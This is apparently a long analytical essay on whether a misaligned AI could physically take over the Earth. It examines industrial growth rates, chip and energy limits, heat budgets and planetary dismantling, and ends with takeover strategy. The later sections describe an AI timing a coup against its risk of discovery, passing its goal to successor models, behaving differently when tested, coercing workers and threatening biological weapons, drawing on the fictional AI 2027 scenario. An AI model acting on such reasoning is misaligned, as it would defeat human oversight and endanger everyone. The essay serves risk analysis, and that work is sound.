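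Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and houses are of little use for building factories. Robots would not be the main constraint either. The model has more than 20 million robots after about four years of running plants day and night, and hundreds of millions after eight. The early growth is broadly similar to what Denain and Rivière thought possible if demand took off.

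Binder assumes that a single planner decides where all investment goes and makes no mistakes. This is unrealistic for a market economy, where companies might build too many robot factories and too few power stations. It better describes an AI that has taken control of industry, if the AI is competent enough. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, a planner who wants as much as possible of some product in the distant future should first build up the industries that make the whole economy grow fastest, and switch to the product only near the end. Binder remarks that it hardly matters whether the product is electricity or shoes. The same would be true of paperclips, so a patient paperclip maximiser might make almost none for years.

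An AI might also start with a small automated industry inside the ordinary economy. In Binder's simple model, the automated part reinvests everything it makes and investors add to it every year. If they add 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in structures, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years, compared with about twelve years if they add 0.1%. Making the investment 130 times smaller adds only seven years because most of the growth comes from compounding.

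In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion a year, which a large technology company could afford. So an AI that started small would not necessarily be far behind one with a whole country's support, but it would have to keep growing for about a decade without anyone stopping it. The model also assumes that a small industry can be a scaled-down copy of a large one, but a leading chip factory costs more than $20 billion and nobody can build one at a thousandth of the size.

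### How much of itself a factory has to make

In 1980, a NASA summer study called *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* included a design for a robot factory on the Moon that could copy itself. A "seed" of about 100 tons of equipment would use local rock and sunlight to make another factory like itself within about a year. The designers had to work out how many of its own parts the factory could make, which they called closure. They recognised that some parts, such as microchips, might be harder to make there than to send from Earth.

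Even a small gap in closure can stop growth from compounding. If a factory can make a share *c* of its own mass, and outsiders supply *I* tonnes of the remaining parts each year, then it can add at most

*I* / (1 − *c*)

tonnes of new factory a year. At 96% closure, each imported tonne is enough for 25 tonnes of new factory. That is a very good return, but the total can double again and again only if the imports double as well. An AI that could make everything except chips would therefore still depend on whoever made the chips. It could get round this for a while by stockpiling, since chips are small and light, and a large enough stock might last for several doublings.

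Chips may be the hardest part to supply on Earth too. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers how AI could help improve AI through better software, better chip designs and greater chip production. Of these, chip production probably has the longest delay. When a reader asked whether chips would hold back growth, Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that they would be only a small share of the equipment in a fast-growing economy, and that companies could make up for long delays by expanding production further in advance. He admitted that he had not looked into chips in detail, and that his model might hide them within a larger industry.

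Binder's reply depends heavily on how much computing power an AI worker needs. He assumes that a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 people, which is roughly $3,300 each. He bases this on researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, but Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If an AI worker needed a thousand times as much computing power as Binder assumes, each would cost about $3.3 million. Binder agrees that this could slow growth a great deal, though he expects the cost to fall quickly.

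Many machines in an automated economy could run on older chips, which are easier to make. Even so, the chip shortage could be serious in the first few years. Binder's small share of output applies to an economy that has already reached its best mix of industries, but today's economy has to reach that mix with the chip plants it has.

### The last jobs, the rules and the customers

Some tasks may be hard to automate even when machines can do nearly everything else. Binder replies that people who lose other jobs could do those tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The calculation is the same as for a lunar factory with 95% closure. As Lee pointed out, though, the remaining work could be scattered across mines and telephone poles all over the world, and former accountants would have to move there and learn it.

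The reply works for a company with willing employees, but not for an AI trying to survive without people. A machine economy that could grow 20-fold with human help might not grow at all if the humans stopped working. So 95% automation could bring most of the industrial explosion and still leave an AI dependent on people, who might have little idea how much power that gave them.

Regulation and slow adoption could hold back growth even if the technology worked. Binder accepts that they would cause delays but doubts they could stop growth. If one American state banned the robots, companies could build in the next state, and if the United States banned them, China could build a far larger industrial base. He considers a few years' delay negligible because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when forecasting the date, but a few extra years could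 help anyone trying to make the systems safe.

His argument about competition is strongest for ordinary factories, which almost any country can build. It is weaker for advanced chips, because only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and a few countries acting together could restrict who gets those machines. A rival could still use older chips, but would probably grow more slowly.

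Another objection is that nobody would buy so many goods: people would not want twice as many cars every year, and a company that made them would go bankrupt. *The Autofac Era*, an essay on a future of automated factories, assumes that without artificial general intelligence only humans want things, so the economy must keep serving human consumers. On that assumption, demand could eventually limit growth. But Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Governments might also want an almost unlimited number of weapons if they feared that a rival was building more.

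The objection fails against a paperclip maximiser because it assumes that production needs human customers, whereas this AI wants the paperclips itself. The AI would need to sell things only while it still had to buy from people.

### Why many economists expect much less

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated that AI would raise American GDP by only about 1% in total over ten years. He calculated that companies would find it worthwhile to hand over a little under 5% of tasks to AI in that time, and multiplied that share by the average saving of about 14%. This gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%, and some extra investment brings the effect on GDP to around 1%.

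Binder complains that Acemoglu's estimate assumes AI stays roughly as it was in 2023, and AI can do far more now. But the estimate does not contradict Binder's calculation, because Acemoglu starts with AI doing about 5% of tasks and Binder starts with machines doing all of them. Binder himself says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

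In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the models between these extremes and find that growth depends heavily on how well machines can replace people. If production still needs people for something essential, growth eventually depends on their work, however cheap everything else becomes. If machines can do everything, equipment can multiply without human labour and growth can be much faster. The paper does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

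The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* bases its doubts on research rather than labour, citing evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, so each new advance takes more scientists than the last. This weakens forecasts in which AI keeps speeding up its own inventions. Tamay Besiroglu is more hopeful in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth in Asterisk, where he points out that any number of people or machines can use an idea at once, unlike a building, so a larger workforce can benefit from every discovery. Falling research productivity is a serious problem for Davidson and Hadshar's forecast of doubling times of days or weeks, which would require a great deal of invention. It matters much less for Binder's estimate of about a year, which assumes no new technology once machines can do all the work.

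Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That is right, though Binder's wording sometimes hides it. In the title of his August essay, he writes that artificial general intelligence "will" set off an explosion, but his tables show only how fast industry could grow if robots could do every job and someone chose to reinvest nearly everything. The tables are good evidence against the claim that factories and mines are inherently too slow for rapid growth. They don't show whether robots will ever be able to do every job, and Lee and Cotra would still disagree about that even if they both accepted every figure.

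## Energy, ore and heat: how much of the Earth could be converted

If machines could double industry every year, as Binder's tables suggest, they would soon need more ore, energy and cooling than industry has ever used. The paperclip story ends with an AI converting the whole Earth, which is partly a claim about quantities that can be tested with arithmetic. Calculations below without a named author are new, rough estimates from published figures.

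### Seven years of ore

Steelmakers produced 1,849 million tonnes of steel in 2025, according to *World Steel in Figures 2026*, a report by the industry association worldsteel. A paperclip weighs about a gram, so that much steel would make about 1.8 quadrillion paperclips.

Tuck (2026), in *Iron Ore*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, estimates that the world's known ore contains more than 260 billion tonnes of iron. Miners extract about 1.6 billion tonnes of iron a year, so the known ore would last more than 160 years at the present rate. But suppose steel output doubled every year from its 2025 level, and all the iron came from ore. The ore would run out after *n* years, where

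1.85 × (2^*n* − 1) = 260

This makes *n* about seven. If geologists then found as much ore again, it would last only one more year.

An AI that had used up the known ore would still have plenty of iron. Geologists' ore estimates include only deposits that someone might one day want to mine, but ordinary rock is about 5% iron. The Earth's crust contains roughly 1.3 billion billion tonnes of iron, five million times as much as the known ore. Binder argued in his interview with Moorhouse that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth, and for iron he is clearly right. The main drawback of using rock that contains less iron is that extracting it takes more energy.

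Most of the iron in rock is bound to oxygen. Separating the iron from the oxygen takes at least 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron, however good the furnace, which is roughly what a kettle uses in 40 minutes. The best steelworks already use no more than about twice this minimum, so better technology could cut their energy use by about half at most.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives the sunlight the Earth intercepts as about 175 petawatts, or 175 million billion watts. Refining all the iron in the crust would take all of that sunlight for about 1,600 years, even at the theoretical minimum energy. In practice it would take much longer, because the AI would have to dig up and crush about 20 tonnes of rock for each tonne of iron.

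The crust is less than half a per cent of the Earth's mass. Iron makes up about a third of the planet, but most of it is in the core, which begins 2,900 kilometres down. Most of the other two-thirds is oxygen, silicon and magnesium, so an AI that made only steel paperclips could not turn the whole planet into them even with unlimited energy.

### How fast a power supply can grow

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce the energy that was needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. This limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow. If the payback time is *T*, the growth rate *g* cannot be higher than

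*g* = 1 / *T*

and the doubling time cannot be shorter than about 0.69 × *T*. With a payback time of ten days, the panels could not double in less than a week, even if every watt they produced went into making more panels.

In the fourth part of his series, Binder asks how quickly an energy source could generate as much energy as was used to build it. He estimates that a large solar farm takes about 1.6 years with present technology, counting all the energy its suppliers use. In one version of his model of a fully automated economy, switching from today's energy sources to ordinary solar farms lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 17. Oil, gas and coal would allow faster growth, but Binder points out that burning them would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out.

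Solar panels take so much energy to make largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Short-lived equipment suits a fast-growing economy, so Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, turn about a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre including the staples, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel.

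By Binder's figures, the film alone would take little more than a day to generate the energy used to make it. A working system also needs cables, equipment to raise the voltage, and batteries for the night. He chooses batteries that store energy by turning rust into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again, because iron ore takes little energy to obtain. If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres, the whole system takes about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into the electrical equipment, mostly the power line.

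The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and as with robot factories, that cost weighs more heavily the faster the economy grows. Binder therefore adds a term that rises with the growth rate:

*g* × (*T* + *g* × *S*) = 1

Here *S* measures the energy needed to build the factories relative to the energy that passes through them. For the 1,000-kilometre system with batteries, *T* is 10.4 days and *S* is 154 days squared, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time it takes to build factories and process materials raises this to 16 days. The table gives his results for four designs.

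| Solar system | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, with factories and delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

These designs exist only on paper, and Binder says the precise numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. The AI model Claude helped with the designs and estimated the factories' weight and construction time. Nobody makes this kind of solar cell on a large scale yet. Researchers have tested a catalyst in the batteries for only a few hundred hours, and it would need to last a year. The calculation also assumes plenty of robots and very little waiting between steps. But the result does not depend on any one of these guesses. With factories as heavy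 as today's, Binder still gets a doubling time of about a month, and with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain, doubling takes between ten days and a month.

A bigger caveat is that the calculation covers only the energy supply. If energy were free and nothing else changed, Binder's automated economy would still take five or six months to double, because it would also need steel and machine tools. Binder thinks robots and computer chips might slow growth more than energy does, since their supply chains are much longer, but he has no comparable estimate for them. His work shows that a shortage of energy need not stop industry from doubling in weeks, but not that industry as a whole could double that fast.

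### Eight doublings to cover the land

Binder's film would supply an average of about 40 watts per square metre, so covering all the land on Earth with it would produce about 6 petawatts. *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy's 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, gives the world's current power use as about 18 terawatts. Six petawatts is about 330 times as much, which is only a little over eight doublings. Power would reach that level in about eight years if it doubled every year, or in about four and a half months at Binder's doubling time of 16 days.

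Six petawatts is also generous, because it assumes Antarctica and Siberia are as sunny as a good solar farm site. Covering every ocean with floating panels too would add less than two more doublings.

Some materials would run short sooner. By Binder's figures, known reserves of caesium and iodine, both used in the light-absorbing layers, would run out at well under 100 terawatts, after about two doublings. Seawater contains much more iodine, and other designs might do without caesium. Tin reserves would run out below one petawatt.

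Copper may be a more serious problem than Binder suggests. He writes that it would begin to run short only once panels covered most of the land. But his table gives a requirement of 884 million tonnes per petawatt, and known resources are 1.5 billion tonnes. That is enough for about 1.7 petawatts, or panels covering 28% of the land. Aluminium could replace copper in much of the wiring, so a shortage probably would not stop an AI, though it would have to redesign the system.

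The full system would also contain 164 billion tonnes of iron, mostly in batteries and power-line towers. That is nearly two-thirds of the iron in the world's known ore, and the AI would have to recycle it every year because the equipment wouldn't last longer. A paperclip maximiser that followed this plan would put most of the easily mined iron into its power supply, leaving much less for paperclips.

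Once the AI had covered the land with solar panels, it could get no more solar power there. If it used all 6 petawatts to refine iron with perfect efficiency, it would need about 45,000 years to refine all the iron in the crust. So an AI confined to the Earth's surface might build an enormous industry within a decade and still take longer than recorded history to convert even the crust.

### Too much power would overheat the planet

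An AI could try to get round the shortage of land with nuclear power, or by collecting sunlight in space and beaming the energy down. But nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose much heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so its temperature rises until the outgoing heat matches the incoming energy.

Murphy gives the figures for working this out. The Earth reflects about 29% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs roughly 123 petawatts. To radiate that much, it needs an effective temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer than this because greenhouse gases trap heat. If machines add *P* petawatts from sources other than sunlight on the ground, the effective temperature becomes

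255 × (1 + *P* / 123)^¼

Adding as much power as the Earth already absorbs from the Sun would raise its temperature by about 48 degrees. Adding 6 petawatts, as much as solar panels on all the land could provide, would raise it by about 3 degrees. The actual warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas.

To show that economic growth cannot go on for ever, Murphy calculated that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, close to its historical rate, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. That takes about 14 doublings, so if power use doubled every year instead, the machines would be producing enough heat to bring the surface to that temperature after about 14 years. The oceans would absorb enough heat to delay the full warming by decades, but the land would warm sooner. An AI might tolerate a much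 hotter planet than people could, but it would still need to keep its chips cool, which gets harder as the surroundings warm.

Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but dark panels absorb more light than sand, snow or grass. Covering all the land with them might add several watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the globe, compared with Murphy's figure of about one watt per square metre for the present imbalance from climate change.

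On Earth, then, either land or heat would limit an AI's power supply, depending on the source it chose. The supply could double perhaps eight to fourteen times from today's level. This does limit the paperclip story, but it would begin to help people only after the AI's industry had become hundreds of times larger than theirs.

### Machines that eat living things

The calculations so far concern ordinary industry. In 2000 Freitas studied a different danger, microscopic machines that copy themselves by consuming living things. He wanted to work out how fast they could spread if someone built them, though nobody knows whether that is possible. People usually call this scenario "grey goo", but Freitas calls it "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment.

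He explains that living things would suit such machines better than rock because plants and animals contain both carbon to build with and chemical energy to run on. Most rock has already reacted with oxygen, so it will not burn. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock produces less than a millionth of a watt, while designs for such machines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. There is also no sunlight below the surface, so the machines could not keep consuming rock down through the planet.

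Living things would be much easier to convert. Freitas estimated that the smallest machine able to convert them would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, one machine and its copies could use up the carbon in every living thing in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to carry the machines around the world from a single place, but releasing them in many places at once would remove most of that delay.

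Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, and he put the mass of all living things at about 5 trillion tonnes. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to convert all of it. He thought this much warming was close to what people would notice immediately, so they would have time to respond. Faster machines would get hotter and be easier to detect. He recommended that satellites watch the whole Earth for unexplained hot spots.

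The 20-month estimate assumes that the machines try to hide. Freitas's table shows that if they let the Earth warm to the boiling point of water, the last doubling, which would convert half of all living matter, could take about 12 days. In May 2000 the programmer Hal Finney wrote on a mailing list that the 20-month scenario made no sense, because people were bound to detect the machines at some point anyway. Another reader, Peter McCluskey, questioned the assumption that all the heat would have to slow the machines down.

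Finney also complained that Freitas had matched very advanced defences against crude attackers. The defenders include tiny robots that check every cell on the planet, while the attackers use energy less efficiently than green plants. Yudkowsky agreed, and endorsed Finney's remark that such machines could have wiped out the world ten times over before anyone had built the defence. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that people would have time to stop the attackers, but the heat limit itself holds up better, at least for machines as wasteful as Freitas assumed. He mentioned that machines releasing a thousandth as much heat were theoretically possible and could complete the last doubling in about a quarter of an hour without boiling the Earth's water, but he knew of no design for one.

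Freitas also considered solar-powered machines made of the common elements in rock, such as silicon, aluminium and iron. He assumed they would cover all the land and collect about 6 petawatts, the same as Binder's much later figure for solar film. If converting each kilogram took 100 megajoules, they would need about 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre of the ground and, at that rate, about 260,000 years to convert the first kilometre. Even very advanced machines would be short of energy if they relied on the sunlight that falls on land.

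The machines Freitas describes could destroy life on Earth quickly but convert the planet itself only very slowly, because living things form a thin, energy-rich layer over a vast amount of rock that contains almost no usable energy.

### Taking a planet apart

To convert the whole Earth, an AI would have to reach its deep interior, and the surest way to do that would be to take the planet apart. That means lifting every piece far enough away that gravity does not pull it back. For a ball of uniform density with mass *M* and radius *R*, the energy required is

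3*GM*² / 5*R*

where *G* is the gravitational constant. With the radius and average density that Freitas gives for the Earth, this comes to about 2.2 × 10³² joules. The true figure is about a tenth higher because the core is denser than the rest.

That is roughly 38 megajoules for every kilogram of the planet, nearly six times the minimum energy needed to refine a kilogram of iron. The sunlight reaching the Earth would take over 40 million years to supply it. But this is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and the full 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would supply the same energy in about a week.

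In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how a civilisation might collect that much energy. Their main subject is why no one has seen any sign of aliens. They argue that humanity could one day send self-copying probes to millions of galaxies using about six hours of the Sun's output. To collect it, they propose a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun, built from the planet Mercury.

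Mercury is close to the Sun and has much weaker gravity than the Earth. Taking it apart needs less than a hundredth as much energy. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. The panels power machines that launch material into space, where other machines turn it into more collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury so that it can launch material faster. They make five assumptions:

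- The collectors deliver a third of the solar energy that falls on them.
- The first panels cover one square kilometre.
- A tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet.
- It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.
- Half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material leaving in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg think the details matter little, because as long as each collector helps to build more of them, a few rounds of growth will be enough to dismantle the planet. That is true of the energy supply, but they give much less attention to heat. They mention that cooling Mercury's core could be a problem, and suggest that the project might use the core's heat for power.

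Heat looks like a much bigger problem than that suggests. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that for every joule spent on lifting material, nine go into breaking chemical bonds, processing or waste. Suppose just one of those nine joules became heat on Mercury. To radiate that heat away over four years, the surface would have to reach about 7,600 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun. If the machines could stand 1,000 kelvin, a dull red heat, radiating the heat away would take more than 13,000 years.

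For the Earth, the same calculation gives about 250,000 years. Engineers might shorten this a great deal by launching material while it was still hot, doing most of the processing in space, or building radiators much larger than the planet. But to finish in decades, a launch system would have to waste very little energy on the planet. The Sun emits enough energy in a week to take the Earth apart, but nothing people know how to build could use it that quickly.

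The AI would also have little reason to start with the Earth's core. To dismantle the Earth, it would first need an industry in space large enough to capture a good part of the Sun's output, and by then it could use asteroids and smaller planets, which are easier to take apart. Mercury alone contains well over a hundred times as much iron as the Earth's crust. A maximiser would still get to the Earth's core eventually, since its goal has no upper limit.

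### "Made of atoms"

Yudkowsky famously argued that an AI need not hate people to kill them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Taken literally, this gives a paperclip maximiser only a weak reason to kill anyone. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for four paperclips. The world's 8.3 billion people contain about 33,000 tonnes in total, which today's steelworks produce in roughly nine minutes.

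People would also be a poor source of carbon or energy. By Freitas's figures, a 70-kilogram person contains about 16 kilograms of carbon, so humanity holds about 1/8,000 of the carbon in living things. Burning everyone would release enough energy to run the present world economy for about four days. Solar panels covering the land would produce that much energy in about a quarter of an hour.

The line makes better sense if "atoms" stands for resources in general. People need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI's industry would compete for all three long before it had any use for their bodies. Farmers grow crops on about a ninth of the world's land. An AI that built solar farms wherever was most convenient might begin in deserts, which are sunny and mostly empty, so people could lose very little at first.

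People might then lose the rest of the land quickly. Once solar panels cover an eighth of it, they need only three more doublings to cover all of it. That takes three years if the panels double every year, or seven weeks at the 16-day doubling time that Binder's energy calculation allows. The world's grain stocks would last about four months, so at the faster rate people could still have food in store when the last fields disappeared, but nowhere to grow the next harvest.

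## What follows for takeover risk if the physical steps are slow

Land and heat would limit an AI's industry only after it had grown far larger than anything people have built. The earlier years, when an AI would still be trying to get robots and factories, matter more for human safety. Lee argues that this stage will take decades and infers that people would have time to prevent a takeover. Proponents reply that an AI could wait that long.

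### Guarding the machinery

Lee wrote in Understanding AI that any takeover would be a "gradual, multi-decade process". He would therefore focus less on giving AI the right goals and more on keeping people in control of the physical world, an approach he calls physicalism. He argues that some AIs will have harmful goals whatever their makers do, just as every society has some criminals, but that these AIs would struggle to do much damage while people controlled the power plants, factories, vehicles and weapons.

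Lee advised that the computers that run power plants and pipelines should not connect directly to the internet, and that armed forces should make sure human operators keep control of their drones. The United States had promised in 2022 not to put AI in control of nuclear weapons, and he hoped other countries would do the same. In 2024, China agreed with the United States that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Lee also considered driverless cars, which are still rare. He thought they might need a manual override, and that society might have to limit their number if nobody can make them safe from hacking.

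Most of this is sensible even if AI never tries to take over, because the same precautions protect against terrorists and hostile governments. But cutting a site off from the internet gives it only limited protection. The Iranian enrichment plant in Lee's list of cyberattacks was cut off, and the worm still got in, probably on a USB stick. A human operator also adds little protection if he does whatever an AI recommends.

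A bigger problem is that people can change course only if they notice something is wrong, and an AI waiting for a better moment to act would behave much like one that shared human goals.

### Why an AI might wait

An AI with an open-ended goal has a reason to be patient. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, explains why its fictional AI doesn't attempt a coup as soon as one might succeed. If the AI reached space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually use, but it could lose everything if a coup failed, because people would still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical power.

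But waiting is risky too. If people have a chance *q* each year of discovering what the AI is planning and stopping it, its chance of getting through *t* years is

(1 − *q*)^*t*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a misaligned AI runs a 10% risk of discovery each year. It then has a 35% chance of going undetected for ten years and a 4% chance of going undetected for thirty. Suppose also that a takeover attempt would succeed 5% of the time today and 90% of the time once the AI has plenty of robots. If building the robots takes ten years, waiting gives the AI a 31% chance of success, so it should wait. If building them takes thirty years, waiting gives it less than a 4% chance, so it would do better to try immediately. This result depends on the risk of discovery, and at 1% a year even a thirty-year wait would be worthwhile. Still, slow robot production could help people by giving them longer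 to catch a misaligned AI and by giving the AI a reason to act while it is weak.

The AI would also have to preserve its goal when it was replaced. AI companies replace their models every few months, and at one replacement every four months, there would be 90 in thirty years. Unless the AI could hide a copy of itself, it would need to make each successor share its goal. The AI in the scenario manages this, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues call it a difficult technical problem, and human researchers have not solved the similar problem of making AIs share human goals.

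Joe Carlsmith notes in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that the classic arguments for AI risk assume an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is hard, the AI has to weigh a risky attempt against what it could get by cooperating. An AI with modest goals might prefer to cooperate. A paperclip maximiser would still prefer takeover, because nobody would agree to give it the whole planet, so it would only have to decide when to try.

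It is uncertain how much people would learn while the AI waited. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, says that AI systems can already detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Decades of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of good intentions. But researchers could use those decades to get better at inspecting models from the inside, which would raise the yearly chance of discovery.

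### Where the robots come in

AI 2027 is the most detailed published story of an AI that waits before taking over. In the version where AI developers keep racing, a leading American company has an AI called Agent-4, whose training rewarded success at tasks more reliably than honesty. Researchers find signs that it is working against them. A committee of company managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

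| Date in the story | What the AI does | Who does most of the physical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2027 | Becomes a trusted adviser to the company and the government | People |
| 2028 | Plans new industrial zones in the United States, as a Chinese AI does in China | People under AI direction, then more and more robots |
| 2029 | Merges with its Chinese rival under a peace treaty | Robots in the zones, people elsewhere |
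| 2030 | Kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Robots |

Agent-5 gains its influence through ordinary office politics and lobbying, and officials listen to it because its advice is good. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not give it the ability to talk anyone into anything, because they doubt that even a superintelligence could do that to a typical person. Their story therefore does not depend on the kind of loyalty that Lee thought an AI could never inspire.

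In AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control. They could probably still switch Agent-5 off then, but nobody with the authority to do so wants to, so they lose control before the robots arrive. If the robots arrived in 2040 instead of 2029, Agent-5 could still run the country in the meantime, but officials would have to go on trusting it for eleven more years.

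The physical steps in the story happen much faster than other estimates suggest. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month, about twenty times the rate at which companies now install industrial robots. That is more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible for humanoids even two years after that date. Kokotajlo and Lifland get this rate by assuming that a million superintelligences could convert existing industry about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain.

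Kokotajlo accepts part of the embodiment objection. He told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that a superintelligence would at first be limited by its inability to act directly on the physical world. He expects it to turn car factories into robot factories and create a robot economy within months. *AI 2027* supports this with the example of Tesla's Shanghai plant, which makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tonnes. Like Hanson's estimate, this comparison leaves out the plant's suppliers, but the scenario's doubling time of about a year for a fully robotic economy is close to Binder's. The assumption that such an economy could get started within a year is weaker.

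People who have worked in factories tend to object to this assumption, pointing out that even folding sheet metal is hard to automate and that permits and deliveries would take years whatever the robots could do. Defenders answer that if AI companies are about to automate their own research, they are probably also close to robots that can build power plants. This may be right, but it gives no reason to expect the robots early if automated research comes late. According to Patel, Ege Erdil gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AIs better than any human expert before 2029.

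When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario, they thought it was close to the single most likely course of events, but their median dates for artificial general intelligence ranged from 2028 to 2035. In late 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and moved his estimate to around 2030. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence in 2027. These revisions mostly followed the pace of software progress, which is poor evidence about how fast anyone could convert a car factory.

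### Ruling people who keep the lights on

If robots come late, an AI that wanted power soon would have to rule while people still did the physical work. Cotra accepts in Planned Obsolescence that this is plausible. Killing everyone would require the AI to be self-sufficient, but keeping firm control of the world while people did essential jobs might not. The AI could also coerce or manipulate some people into building what it needed to become self-sufficient.

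*Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a researcher on AI risk, lists several ways to get such control. An AI could threaten to release biological weapons, or offer technology to countries that cooperated. People might have to take the threat seriously even if the AI depended on them and would die with them, because a paperclip maximiser about to be switched off for good would lose little by carrying it out.

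Kokotajlo and Lifland compare an AI that allies with a hostile country to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, allied with its enemies and destroyed it with an army made up mostly of local people. Cortés did not need many soldiers of his own, but he also had reinforcements from overseas, a smallpox epidemic that weakened the Aztecs, and allies who had wanted to defeat them before he arrived. An AI would similarly do best where people already had reasons to fight one another.

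A country that sheltered an AI would still be exposed to attack while it built the robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, describes an AI that rules through human puppets and argues that other countries could most easily attack it during this period. The AI would therefore want to keep the early construction secret, which would be difficult on the scale of a national industry. But building robots openly would not look suspicious if every other country was doing the same.

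The stability of such control would depend largely on whether the workers could act together. In May 1974, strikers in Northern Ireland brought down its new power-sharing government in two weeks, mainly because power station workers cut the electricity supply. Britain had plenty of soldiers there, but they did not know how to run the stations. By contrast, more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them there by force, made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce in 1944. They helped keep its war industry going until the country was close to defeat.

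The strikers had scarce skills, could organise freely, and faced a government unwilling to shoot them. Germany's forced labourers had none of these advantages. An AI that could read most messages would be well placed to prevent a strike, and it could talk unskilled replacements through much of the work. But Germany also needed guards, and an AI's guards would be people who could change sides until it had armed robots.

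As robots replaced workers, the AI would have fewer people to pay or threaten. For a while this might strengthen the remaining workers, since a few thousand technicians can organise a strike more easily than tens of millions of people scattered around the world. A large data centre often has its own electrical substation, so the technicians could cut its power without blacking out a city. They would lose this leverage once machines could do their jobs, and the AI would have a strong reason to replace the most troublesome of them first.

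Control might also pass to AI without threats. In an interview, AXRP (2021), Christiano described people delegating work to AI systems until there were, for example, 100 billion of them. By then almost everyone active in the world, AIs included, would oppose reversing the change and could prevent it. This could happen over the decades that Lee has in mind without ever looking like an attack.

### A takeover within three years

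Christiano gave a much more urgent warning in November 2026, when he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

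Robots hardly matter to his forecast because of how he defines takeover. He means that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Even the US military is powerful only as long as its two million or so people keep following orders.

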